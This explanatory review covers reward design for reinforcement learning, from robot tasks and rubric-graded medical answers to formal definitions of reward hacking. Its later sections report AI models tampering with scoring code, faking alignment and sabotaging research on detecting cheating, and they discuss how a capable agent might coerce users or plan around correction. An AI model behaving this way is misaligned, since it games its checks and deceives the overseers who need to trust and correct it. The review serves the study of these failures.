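A task metric can also fail to measure what people want. Ma and colleagues used Eureka to teach a simulated humanoid to run, once with speed as the metric and once with a person describing what to improve. The first runner reached a speed of 7.53 and the second 5.58, but 15 of 20 people preferred the second, which was more stable.

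### People as judges

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) calls the reliance on a task metric a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who could write a good metric could arguably write a good reward just as easily. This argument is too strong for pressing a button, where success is easy to check and the hard part is guiding the agent towards it. It is more convincing for driving, where the metric would have to weigh all the same attributes as the reward.

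REvolve therefore asks people to judge the behaviour. In each round, ten people each compare 20 pairs of videos, 30 to 40 seconds long, and tick boxes to say what was good or bad. REvolve turns their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. It keeps a varied population of reward functions instead of only the best one, and the language model can combine terms from two of them.

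In simulated driving, a new group of raters rated REvolve's best agent 1575, just below a human driver's 1586. An agent from a version of Eureka that also used human feedback got 1499, and one trained on an expert-written reward got 1397. The experiments used only two random seeds, so small differences are weak evidence.

The reward worked less well in heavier traffic. Hazra and colleagues used it to train new agents in a simulation with more cars. These agents lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, while the human driver completed all of them. Hazra and colleagues think the agent's vision may be the cause, because it sometimes missed oncoming cars. If so, a better reward would not have helped.

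The method is also expensive. Seven rounds need about 1,400 comparisons, and each round of driving took 16 high-end graphics processors about 50 hours.

### Vision models as judges

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* gives most of the judging to a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. The instruction was to win races, obey the rules of motorsport and be a good sport. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards, and software trained agents on five. The vision-language model compared every pair of agents, and one of the researchers commented on the winner.

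The researchers ran the whole process ten times and compared the final agents with Gran Turismo Sophy. They counted an agent as acceptable if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five Sophy agents.

| Method | Acceptable agents | Better than Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
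| Five agents per round, with a model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The system could occasionally beat Sophy without human help, but its agents usually broke the limits on contact and leaving the track. A few sentences each round from one person made a large difference.

The vision-language model agreed with people who knew the game 74% of the time, nearly as often as those people agreed with each other (79%). But the people had watched only the videos, while the model also had data from the simulator, such as the cars' speeds and positions. With the data alone, it agreed with them 71% of the time, and with video alone, only 63%. Guessing would give 50%. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may be better at watching races.

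The language model also had trouble with weights. Once the researchers retuned the weights, nearly all its rewards could closely match the best one, so it was choosing much the same terms each time. They suggest that better weights could make the system more consistent.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to diagnose failures as well as to rank agents. The model splits an instruction into subtasks, watches videos of each agent, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. It then revises the subtasks and the reward.

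In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk up to a package and push it to a target with its hands. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package. The Reward Design Agent's early reward made the robot lean on the package with its chest, which moved it to the target but didn't follow the instruction. The vision-language model detected the weak hand contact and scored that subtask 0.5. It then rewrote the reward to multiply forward movement by the contact of whichever hand was touching less, so pushing the package forward earned nothing if either hand came off it.

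Over five rounds, the Reward Design Agent's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent averaged 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka completed the tasks slightly more often. The two methods' scores were much closer on 12 simpler tabletop tasks.

However, another vision-language model assigned these scores, also from video. The results show that one model's feedback can produce behaviour that another model scores highly, but both models may miss the same problems. Lee and colleagues also report that the method performs poorly when subtasks conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it.

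### Six methods with similar budgets

Each of these papers reports that its method beats earlier ones, but they use different language models, tasks and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark called BIRD to compare methods under the same conditions. Its main comparison covers six published methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. All six used Claude Opus 5 to write rewards, and all except CARD, which trained four agents per search, trained 40.

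REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the Reward Design Agent did best on the fourth, which involved humanoid robots. None of the other methods was consistently better than another. This version of REvolve ranked agents by the reward or success measure that came with each task instead of using human raters, so the result supports REvolve's search method but does not test its use of human judgement.

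The researchers then tested 30 design choices, some from published methods and some of their own, by adding them to existing methods on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent that earned the most reward during training, instead of the last one
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

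Most of the others had small or uncertain effects. Later rounds of revision also brought smaller gains, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and those rounds mainly adjust the weights. With a budget of 16 rewards, Eureka did about as well on seven of ten tasks by writing them all at once as by revising them over several rounds. Revision helped on three of the harder ones. The original Eureka experiments had found a clearer benefit from revision, but they used a much older language model, whose first attempts may have left more to improve.

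Next, the researchers tried 24 variations of the Reward Design Agent on four tasks. The best, ERA-U, differs from the original in five ways. For example, the language model explains its plan before writing code, the vision-language model receives data from the simulator as well as video, and a new reward replaces the current one only if it does better. A second version, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks agents by the reward or success measure supplied with the task.

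ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, even when the researchers left out the tasks they had used for development. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat the Reward Design Agent. ERA-U's lead over REvolve is less certain. The researchers expect that further searching would produce much better methods.

These results call for caution about newer, more elaborate methods, which BIRD did not test. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a library of reward terms so that good terms survive a bad round, and reports gains over earlier methods of 25.2% on movement tasks and 6.6% on manipulation tasks. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model three roles: inventing new rewards, making cautious repairs and combining good rewards. With the same language model used for every method, it beat Eureka, REvolve and a third method on all six tasks in the paper's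 main table. Both methods may be real improvements, but BIRD's results suggest that their components may help less on other tasks. Both still need a task metric to choose the best reward.

### High scores and strange behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips of trained agents to find out whether high scores meant good behaviour. Without knowing which method had produced each clip, they judged whether the agent had completed the task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally. The table shows how closely their completion ratings matched the benchmark's scores, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship.

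| Tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Robot arm tasks, such as pressing buttons and opening drawers | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies moving, balancing or reaching | 0.57 |
| Helping a patient, such as feeding or scratching an itch | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.26 |

The scores were most trustworthy on the simplest tasks. On the humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 agents earned more than 75% of the reward that the benchmark treats as success, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Many of the agents flailed. To check whether reinforcement learning was causing this behavior, the researchers wrote two simple control programs by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned similar rewards, so the problem was in the benchmark's own reward, which experts had written.

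The patient-care tasks included a more serious case than an ugly walk. A robot had to scratch a simulated patient's itch, and one agent scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

Both raters worked on the project, and two are too few to show how people in general would judge these agents. Their ratings correlated strongly for completion (0.83) but less so for naturalness (0.54). The worst cases don't depend on fine judgements, however. On the humanoid tasks, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the force on the patient's arm was measured rather than rated.

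### What the judge can see

A vision-language model watching the scratching robot might not have done better than the benchmark's reward, because video doesn't show force. The human raters gave the patient-care agents higher scores than the benchmark did, partly because the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the patient. In some other clips, the camera angle hid the outcome completely, but the vision-language model scored them anyway. The researchers discovered this only when they watched the clips themselves.

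The vision-language model was also least reliable on the best agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of high-scoring agents differed from the benchmark's scores by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. If the model can't tell a good agent from a very good one, the search may stop improving. Some of the disagreement may come from the benchmark, though, which gave high scores to some agents that flailed.

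Giving the judge measurements such as force and speed helps it assess what video can't show, but only if somebody knows which measurements matter and the simulator records them.

Measurements also don't determine how to weigh one goal against another. Suppose a language model writes eight rewards for the taxi, which between them produce the fast, middle and slow drives. To choose among them with a task metric, the company must already have decided how many extra minutes it would accept to avoid one hard brake. If it instead prompts a vision-language model to prefer taxis that are "quick but comfortable", the model's preferences will determine that trade-off, and the company may not discover it until passengers complain.

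## How are language-model agents rewarded for work with no single right answer?

Language models do work that is hard to score, such as answering medical questions, writing research reports and maintaining software. Reinforcement learning has succeeded most clearly on the parts of this work whose results a program can check. For the rest, developers usually list the criteria for a good answer and have another language model mark each answer against them.

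### Rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares the model's answer with a known answer or runs its code against tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), training works much as it does with human feedback, except that the program replaces the reward model.

Rewarding answers that pass an automatic check suits mathematics and code because checking an answer takes far less work than producing one, so a model can practise on a huge scale. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with proof-checking software. Such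 software gives no reward for a persuasive but wrong proof, whereas a reward model might give it a high score.

A reward for the final answer doesn't depend on how the model got there. A solution with two errors that cancel out earns as much as a sound one. Code can pass every test and still be so tangled that the next programmer can't change it, and some models pass by cheating, which the next section covers. Many tasks have no answer key. A doctor's advice, for example, has to be correct, clear, cautious and relevant to the patient.

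Developers can combine checkable rewards for closed problems with rewards based on criteria for open-ended ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which the combination did better than either kind alone. Other researchers wrote criteria that penalise unsound steps in mathematical reasoning, even when the final answer is right.

### Marking a medical answer with a rubric

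A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Writing so many by hand would have been expensive, so a language model wrote them. It read each question with a reference answer, listed the criteria, and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A second model, the judge, then decided which criteria an answer met. The reward is

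reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

One question in their medical data is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of dose) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table uses four of the original rubric's seven criteria to mark two invented answers. Answer A recommends 150 and explains why, while Answer B calculates 780 correctly but recommends giving all of it.

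| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the full requirement with the formula | 5 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the test result indicates severe acidity | 2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | 16 in total | 9/16 = 0.56 | 7/16 = 0.44 |

Answer B could harm the patient, yet it scores nearly as high as answer A. The rubric is a weighted sum, so points for good arithmetic make up for a dangerous recommendation.

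Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. A judge with medical knowledge can then give a low mark for a wrong dose even if the answer meets the other criteria. This version gave the best results overall, but a single mark doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues leave the choice between the two methods to the developer.

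### How much the rubrics helped

The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. In one experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on 3,500 of the conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
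| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone accounts for most of the improvement from the first row to the last. The rubric adds about four points. A model given a good reference answer writes a rubric about as useful as one written by a person. Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct.

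The weights mattered little. In a related experiment, the score was 37.2% with the complete rubrics and 38.8% without the importance labels. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes another model will make.

In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards during training and graded the final test, so some of the improvement could come from answers that suit that judge. This is less of a concern on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where the best rubric method did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than using a judge's overall score as the reward.

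### Judges that give credit too easily

GPT-4o-mini was a weak judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B by training the same model with each. A panel of three leading models from different companies, not used in training, checked the judges' decisions. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit were rejected by all three panel members.

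| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that wrongly gave credit, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Decisions that wrongly gave credit, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

The first two rows describe ordinary answers from before training. Training favours whatever earns credit, including answers that earn it by mistake, so a judge that is wrong about one decision in ten at first can end up wrong about most of the new ones. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With the strong judge, the model was still improving when training ended.

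Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as stating the bicarbonate formula without applying it. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

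Better judges help, but they are not reliable on hard cases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, reports that 18 judges were between 56% and 85% accurate on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, compared with 50% for guessing. In another experiment it covers, researchers built eight biases into judges, and models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding as typical tricks.

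A judge that is more accurate on a standard test isn't necessarily more useful for training. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models but led to better policies when used for training.

### What the criteria leave out

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

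The probable reason is that it is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. In the rubrics the researchers examined, 90.2% of the weight was on things to include and 8.6% on errors or things to avoid. A model can earn more of that weight by writing more, and as the answers grew longer, they contained more false claims. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the researchers did only one training run for each condition. The panel's members are also language models, although they agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other.

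Many of the 2026 methods are meant to produce better rubrics. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model research the question before writing criteria, because criteria written from memory are often only loosely connected to the facts of the task. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs the model to write criteria that an answer can't meet through length, templates or keywords. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model learns to write rubrics that agree with people's choices between reports. Agents trained with its rubrics scored higher on every dimension of the report-writing test than agents trained with general rubrics written by people or rubrics written by GPT-5.

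The largest reported gain, in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), needs more caution. A small model's reward rose by 150–160% during training with the new rubrics, compared with 10–20% for two earlier methods. But reward also rose sharply under Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, even though the panel's marks barely improved. The rubric paper's better results on BiGGen Bench, a separate test of many kinds of writing and reasoning, are stronger evidence of improvement.

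Other researchers improve the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading models mark the same answers, takes the median mark for each criterion, and trains a smaller judge to reproduce it. When a criterion concerns something definite, such as a number, the judge also extracts that value so a program can check it.

### Comparing answers within a group

Most of these studies train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares their rewards:

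advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

This normalization loses information when the reward is a sum of several parts. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 point for a safe dose and 1 for a clear explanation. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns 1 point, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the second answer earns both points instead, the average and standard deviation are both 1 and the advantages are still −1 and +1, so the second answer gets no extra credit for meeting both criteria.

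Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, calculate a separate advantage for each reward and then add them:

| Points earned by the two answers | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |

A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Meeting both criteria still counts twice as much as meeting one. Because the method puts every reward on the same scale, the designer has to apply the weights to the advantages instead of the original rewards.

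Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also distinguishes the two cases in the table. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on a task that required models to call software tools, none of the answers in the final test had the correct format. With GDPO, 80.7% of answers had the correct format and average accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 76.3% and 30.2% for GRPO.

The method does not solve the problem of choosing weights. In another experiment, a model earned one reward for solving a mathematics problem and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, so the model learned to do that first and its accuracy suffered. Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 had almost no effect. Giving that reward only for correct answers was more effective. The table shows the results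 on AIME, a difficult school competition.

| Training | Correct | Too long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The same condition would fix the bicarbonate rubric. If the other criteria counted only when the dose was safe, answer B would score 0 and answer A would still score 0.56.

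Because answers are compared within a group, a rubric criterion no longer affects which answers are above average once all of them meet it. *RARE* (2026) therefore replaces such criteria during training and keeps those that still separate good answers from bad ones.

### Credit for individual steps

A research agent may take hundreds of steps, such as searches, notes and drafts, before anyone grades its report. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose two attempts of equal length share their first 30 steps and then diverge for 20 more, and only the first succeeds. The adjustments for the shared steps cancel out, because one attempt has an advantage of +1 and the other −1. But all 20 later steps of the successful attempt get full credit, even if one search led to the success and several others were useless. It takes many attempts to average out such errors.

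One solution is to reward each step. People can label steps as good or bad, but Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is expensive. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) instead proposes step-level rewards that software can verify. Either way, the designer has to know which steps are useful. An agent may also learn to collect rewards for steps without finishing the job, like the delivery robot that waits at a customer's door. Silver and Sutton add that a step towards a long-term goal may bring no immediate benefit or even temporarily make things worse.

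*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses self-distillation to get more detailed feedback from a rubric. The model writes an answer without seeing the rubric. The same model, given extra information from training, then provides a target for each token. This token-level feedback supplements the rubric's total score, which still serves as the reward for the finished answer.

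Developers can also make the task easier to learn. In the study of research reports, agents did better when they worked through the material in chunks and updated a written record of their progress after each one than when they kept everything in one long history.

### What AI companies say about their own rewards

Companies publish much less about their rewards than academic researchers do. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) looked at recent technical reports. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports that it used rubrics and a reward model that writes out its judgements to train DeepSeek-V4 on tasks that are hard to verify. The report on GLM-5, another Chinese model, lists criteria for conversation and role-play data, including creativity, coherence and consistency over a long dialogue. The survey notes that companies often document these practices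 only partly, so outsiders can't tell how much weight each criterion has.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare account of a reward that went wrong. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful language. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward scored answers that mentioned the creatures higher than answers to the same problems that did not.

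OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but goblins also became more common when it was off, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's answers had gone into later training data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but it had already started training GPT-5.5, so it had to add an instruction to its coding agent to suppress mentions of the creatures. If a reward slightly favoured overconfidence, that habit could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice than a word like "goblin", which is easy to count.

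### Rewards from real-world measurements

A judge who grades the bicarbonate answer never finds out what happened to the patient. Silver and Sutton argue that rewards based on such judgments limit what an agent can learn, because it can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They want agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. A grounded reward for a cake recipe could be a rating from someone who ate the cake, rather than a prediction from an expert who only read the recipe.

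Rewards can be based on many measurements of the world, including exam results, energy use, profits and heart rates. No one measurement would produce an assistant that does what its user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that selects and combines them. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or on an exam result for one who wants to learn Spanish.

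The user's feedback then adjusts the combination. If a fitness assistant rewards daily steps heavily and its user reports being exhausted, the network could reduce the weight on steps and increase the weight on sleep. Training has two levels: the agent maximises the weighted combination of measurements, and the network changes the weights to improve the user's satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could therefore guide much of the agent's learning. Silver and Sutton sketch this as one possible approach and do not provide an algorithm or an experiment.

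The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan would fail with a sufficiently capable agent. An agent rewarded for steps recorded by a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force its user to exercise. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user into reporting it.

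Byrnes doesn't think adjusting the weights would help. If a network chooses among rewards built from 100 measurements, and every one of those rewards leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously, it has no safe reward to choose. Today, developers can watch what an agent does, switch it off and correct the reward. Byrnes expects this to stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

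In a later essay, *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are the same in practice, because the reward function can only penalise the lies it detects, though only the first sounds sensible. In *Reward Function Design*, he suggests, among other directions, a reward that depends partly on what the agent is thinking, as he believes human feelings such as pride do. He says that a good reward function probably exists but that nobody, including him, knows how to write it.

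Byrnes's argument is about future agents that learn mostly by reinforcement. He thinks today's language models differ because they get most of their behaviour from imitating human text. He doesn't prove that every combination of measurements would be dangerous, and his examples assume an agent with enough power to coerce people. But Silver and Sutton's plan depends on users noticing problems and reporting them honestly, and they don't explain how to protect that feedback from an agent that gains by controlling it.

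## What do agents do when the reward is slightly wrong?

The fitness assistant that forces its user to exercise is a thought experiment, but milder cases of reward hacking are common. Researchers have found them in video games, simulated epidemics and the training of commercial language models.

Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a good measure becomes a worse guide once people start aiming for it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings.

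### A boat, a brick and a walking robot

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The aim was to finish the race quickly, but the agent also earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. The reward for hitting blocks was a shaping reward that didn't cancel out over each circle, like the one that sent the simulated bicycle in circles.

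Researchers at DeepMind had collected about 60 cases of this kind by 2020. In one, a robot had to stack a red brick on a blue one. It earned a fixed shaping reward for grasping the red brick with the brick's bottom face more than 3 centimetres up, so it turned the brick upside down. In another, a simulated robot was supposed to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting an error in the simulator's physics. The same problem can arise in a deployed system. The designer of a traffic-management agent may assume that the road network's software has no security flaws, and the agent may find one.

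A weaker learning algorithm might have missed these tricks and behaved more as the designer wanted, so a reward that works well today may fail when the algorithm improves. Some surprising solutions are good, though. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo once played a move that astonished experts and helped it win, and nobody has an objective way to distinguish that kind of surprise from the upside-down brick.

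### When is an imperfect reward safe?

Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking its first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the expected return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

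Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy reward that gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, because it never ranks a worse set above a better one.

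This safety disappears once policies can include random choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same return, so an agent can learn nothing from it.

The taxi example shows that even a small error in the reward can matter. Suppose the company's true weight on hard braking is 1.9 and the designer uses 1.7. Under both weights, the slow drive ranks first, the fast one second and the middle one last. Another taxi takes the slow drive on 40% of trips and the middle drive on the rest, averaging 27.6 minutes and 1.8 hard brakes. Lower costs are better.

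| Policy | Cost at 1.7 (proxy) | Cost at 1.9 (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Always fast | 30.2 | 31.4 |
| 40% slow, 60% middle | 30.7 | 31.0 |

The proxy ranks the fast drive above the mixture, and the true reward ranks the mixture above the fast drive, so the pair is hackable. But a taxi that learned the best policy for either weight would always take the slow drive, so the company would lose nothing.

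The theorem is so strong because it covers every stochastic policy. Probabilities vary continuously, so if two rewards differ at all, they rank some pair of stochastic policies in opposite orders. Ruling out bad policies doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for the set of policies within any small margin of the best. It doesn't apply to a finite list of policies, such as those that always take the same action in the same situation. If at least two policies on a finite list behave differently, a useful unhackable proxy exists for that list.

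The definition also doesn't account for how large a reversal is or how likely training is to encounter it. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, but no robot will discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. Unlike the earlier theorem about omitted attributes, theirs needs no assumption about diminishing returns, but it doesn't predict how much harm will follow, which has to be measured by experiment.

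### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote a true reward for each of four simulated environments, then nine flawed versions in total. Some flawed rewards had the wrong weight on one term. Others measured the right concern in the wrong way or in only part of the environment, or left a concern out. They trained agents on the flawed rewards, using neural networks that varied in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the agents on the true rewards.

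| Environment and goal | Flaw in the reward | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short commutes, little acceleration | Penalty on acceleration too small | No fall |
| | Penalty on lane changes too small | Sudden fall |
| | Average speed replaces commuting time | Sudden fall |
| | Speed measured only near the junction | Sudden fall |
| Epidemic: balance health, economic and political costs | Weight on health too small | No fall |
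| | Political cost left out | Sudden fall |
| *Riverraid*, a flying game: score points, fly smoothly | Weight on smooth flying too small | No fall |
| *Riverraid*: score points | Reward for surviving without shooting | No fall |
| Blood sugar: keep the patient's costs low | Health risk replaces cost | Gradual fall |

In the third traffic case, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there, which earned more reward because it kept the average speed higher. Suppose 19 cars are driving at 30 metres per second and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everybody slows to 27, the average speed is 27. If it never moves, the average is 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5. But the average commute gets much longer, because the passengers in the stopped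 car never arrive.

In the epidemic simulation, which was based on Austin, Texas, the agent chose each day whether to tighten, relax or keep restrictions on the population. Larger networks tightened them early, before hospitals filled up. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the public would have faced strict rules when there was little sign of danger. The true reward penalized this as politically damaging.

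More capable agents did not always do worse. In the version of *Riverraid* that rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer, and collected more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in other ways. When the traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell. More testing for infection gave the epidemic agent better information, but its true reward fell slightly. In *Riverraid*, the proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then declined.

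The sudden falls are the most worrying result for a designer, because tests on small networks don't predict them. At some network size, the agent switches to a different strategy rather than gradually merging less often. Checking whether the proxy and the true reward usually agree offers little protection either. Across 30 trajectories per policy, the two were positively correlated in every case except the traffic reward for average speed, and several of the positively correlated cases still ended in hacking.

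Researchers wrote these nine rewards to study flaws, so the results can't show how often ordinary rewards fail. In two of the five cases where the true reward fell, it is debatable whether the agent did anything wrong. Many public-health officials would gladly accept the epidemic agent's policy. In the blood-sugar task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of a dangerous episode but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The agent used more insulin than those savings would cover, but a patient who could afford it might still prefer the lower risk. The traffic results are less debatable, because no driver wants to wait on a slip road indefinitely.

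### Cheating by large language models

Language models now hack rewards in the settings where their developers train and test them. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that recent models had cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the code that scored their work. OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks, where it could read the scoring code, but in fewer than 1% of attempts at a broader set. When METR asked o3 whether its behaviour matched what the user wanted, it said no, so at least some of these failures didn't come from misunderstanding the task.

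An Anthropic study from November 2025 found that learning to cheat in training can lead a model to misbehave in other ways that no reward encouraged. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming environments of the kind Anthropic uses for its own models. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to pretend to share its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users, and try to sabotage the code for research on detecting cheating. Safety training based on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Because the model was given the documents, the study can't show how often a model would start to behave this way without them.

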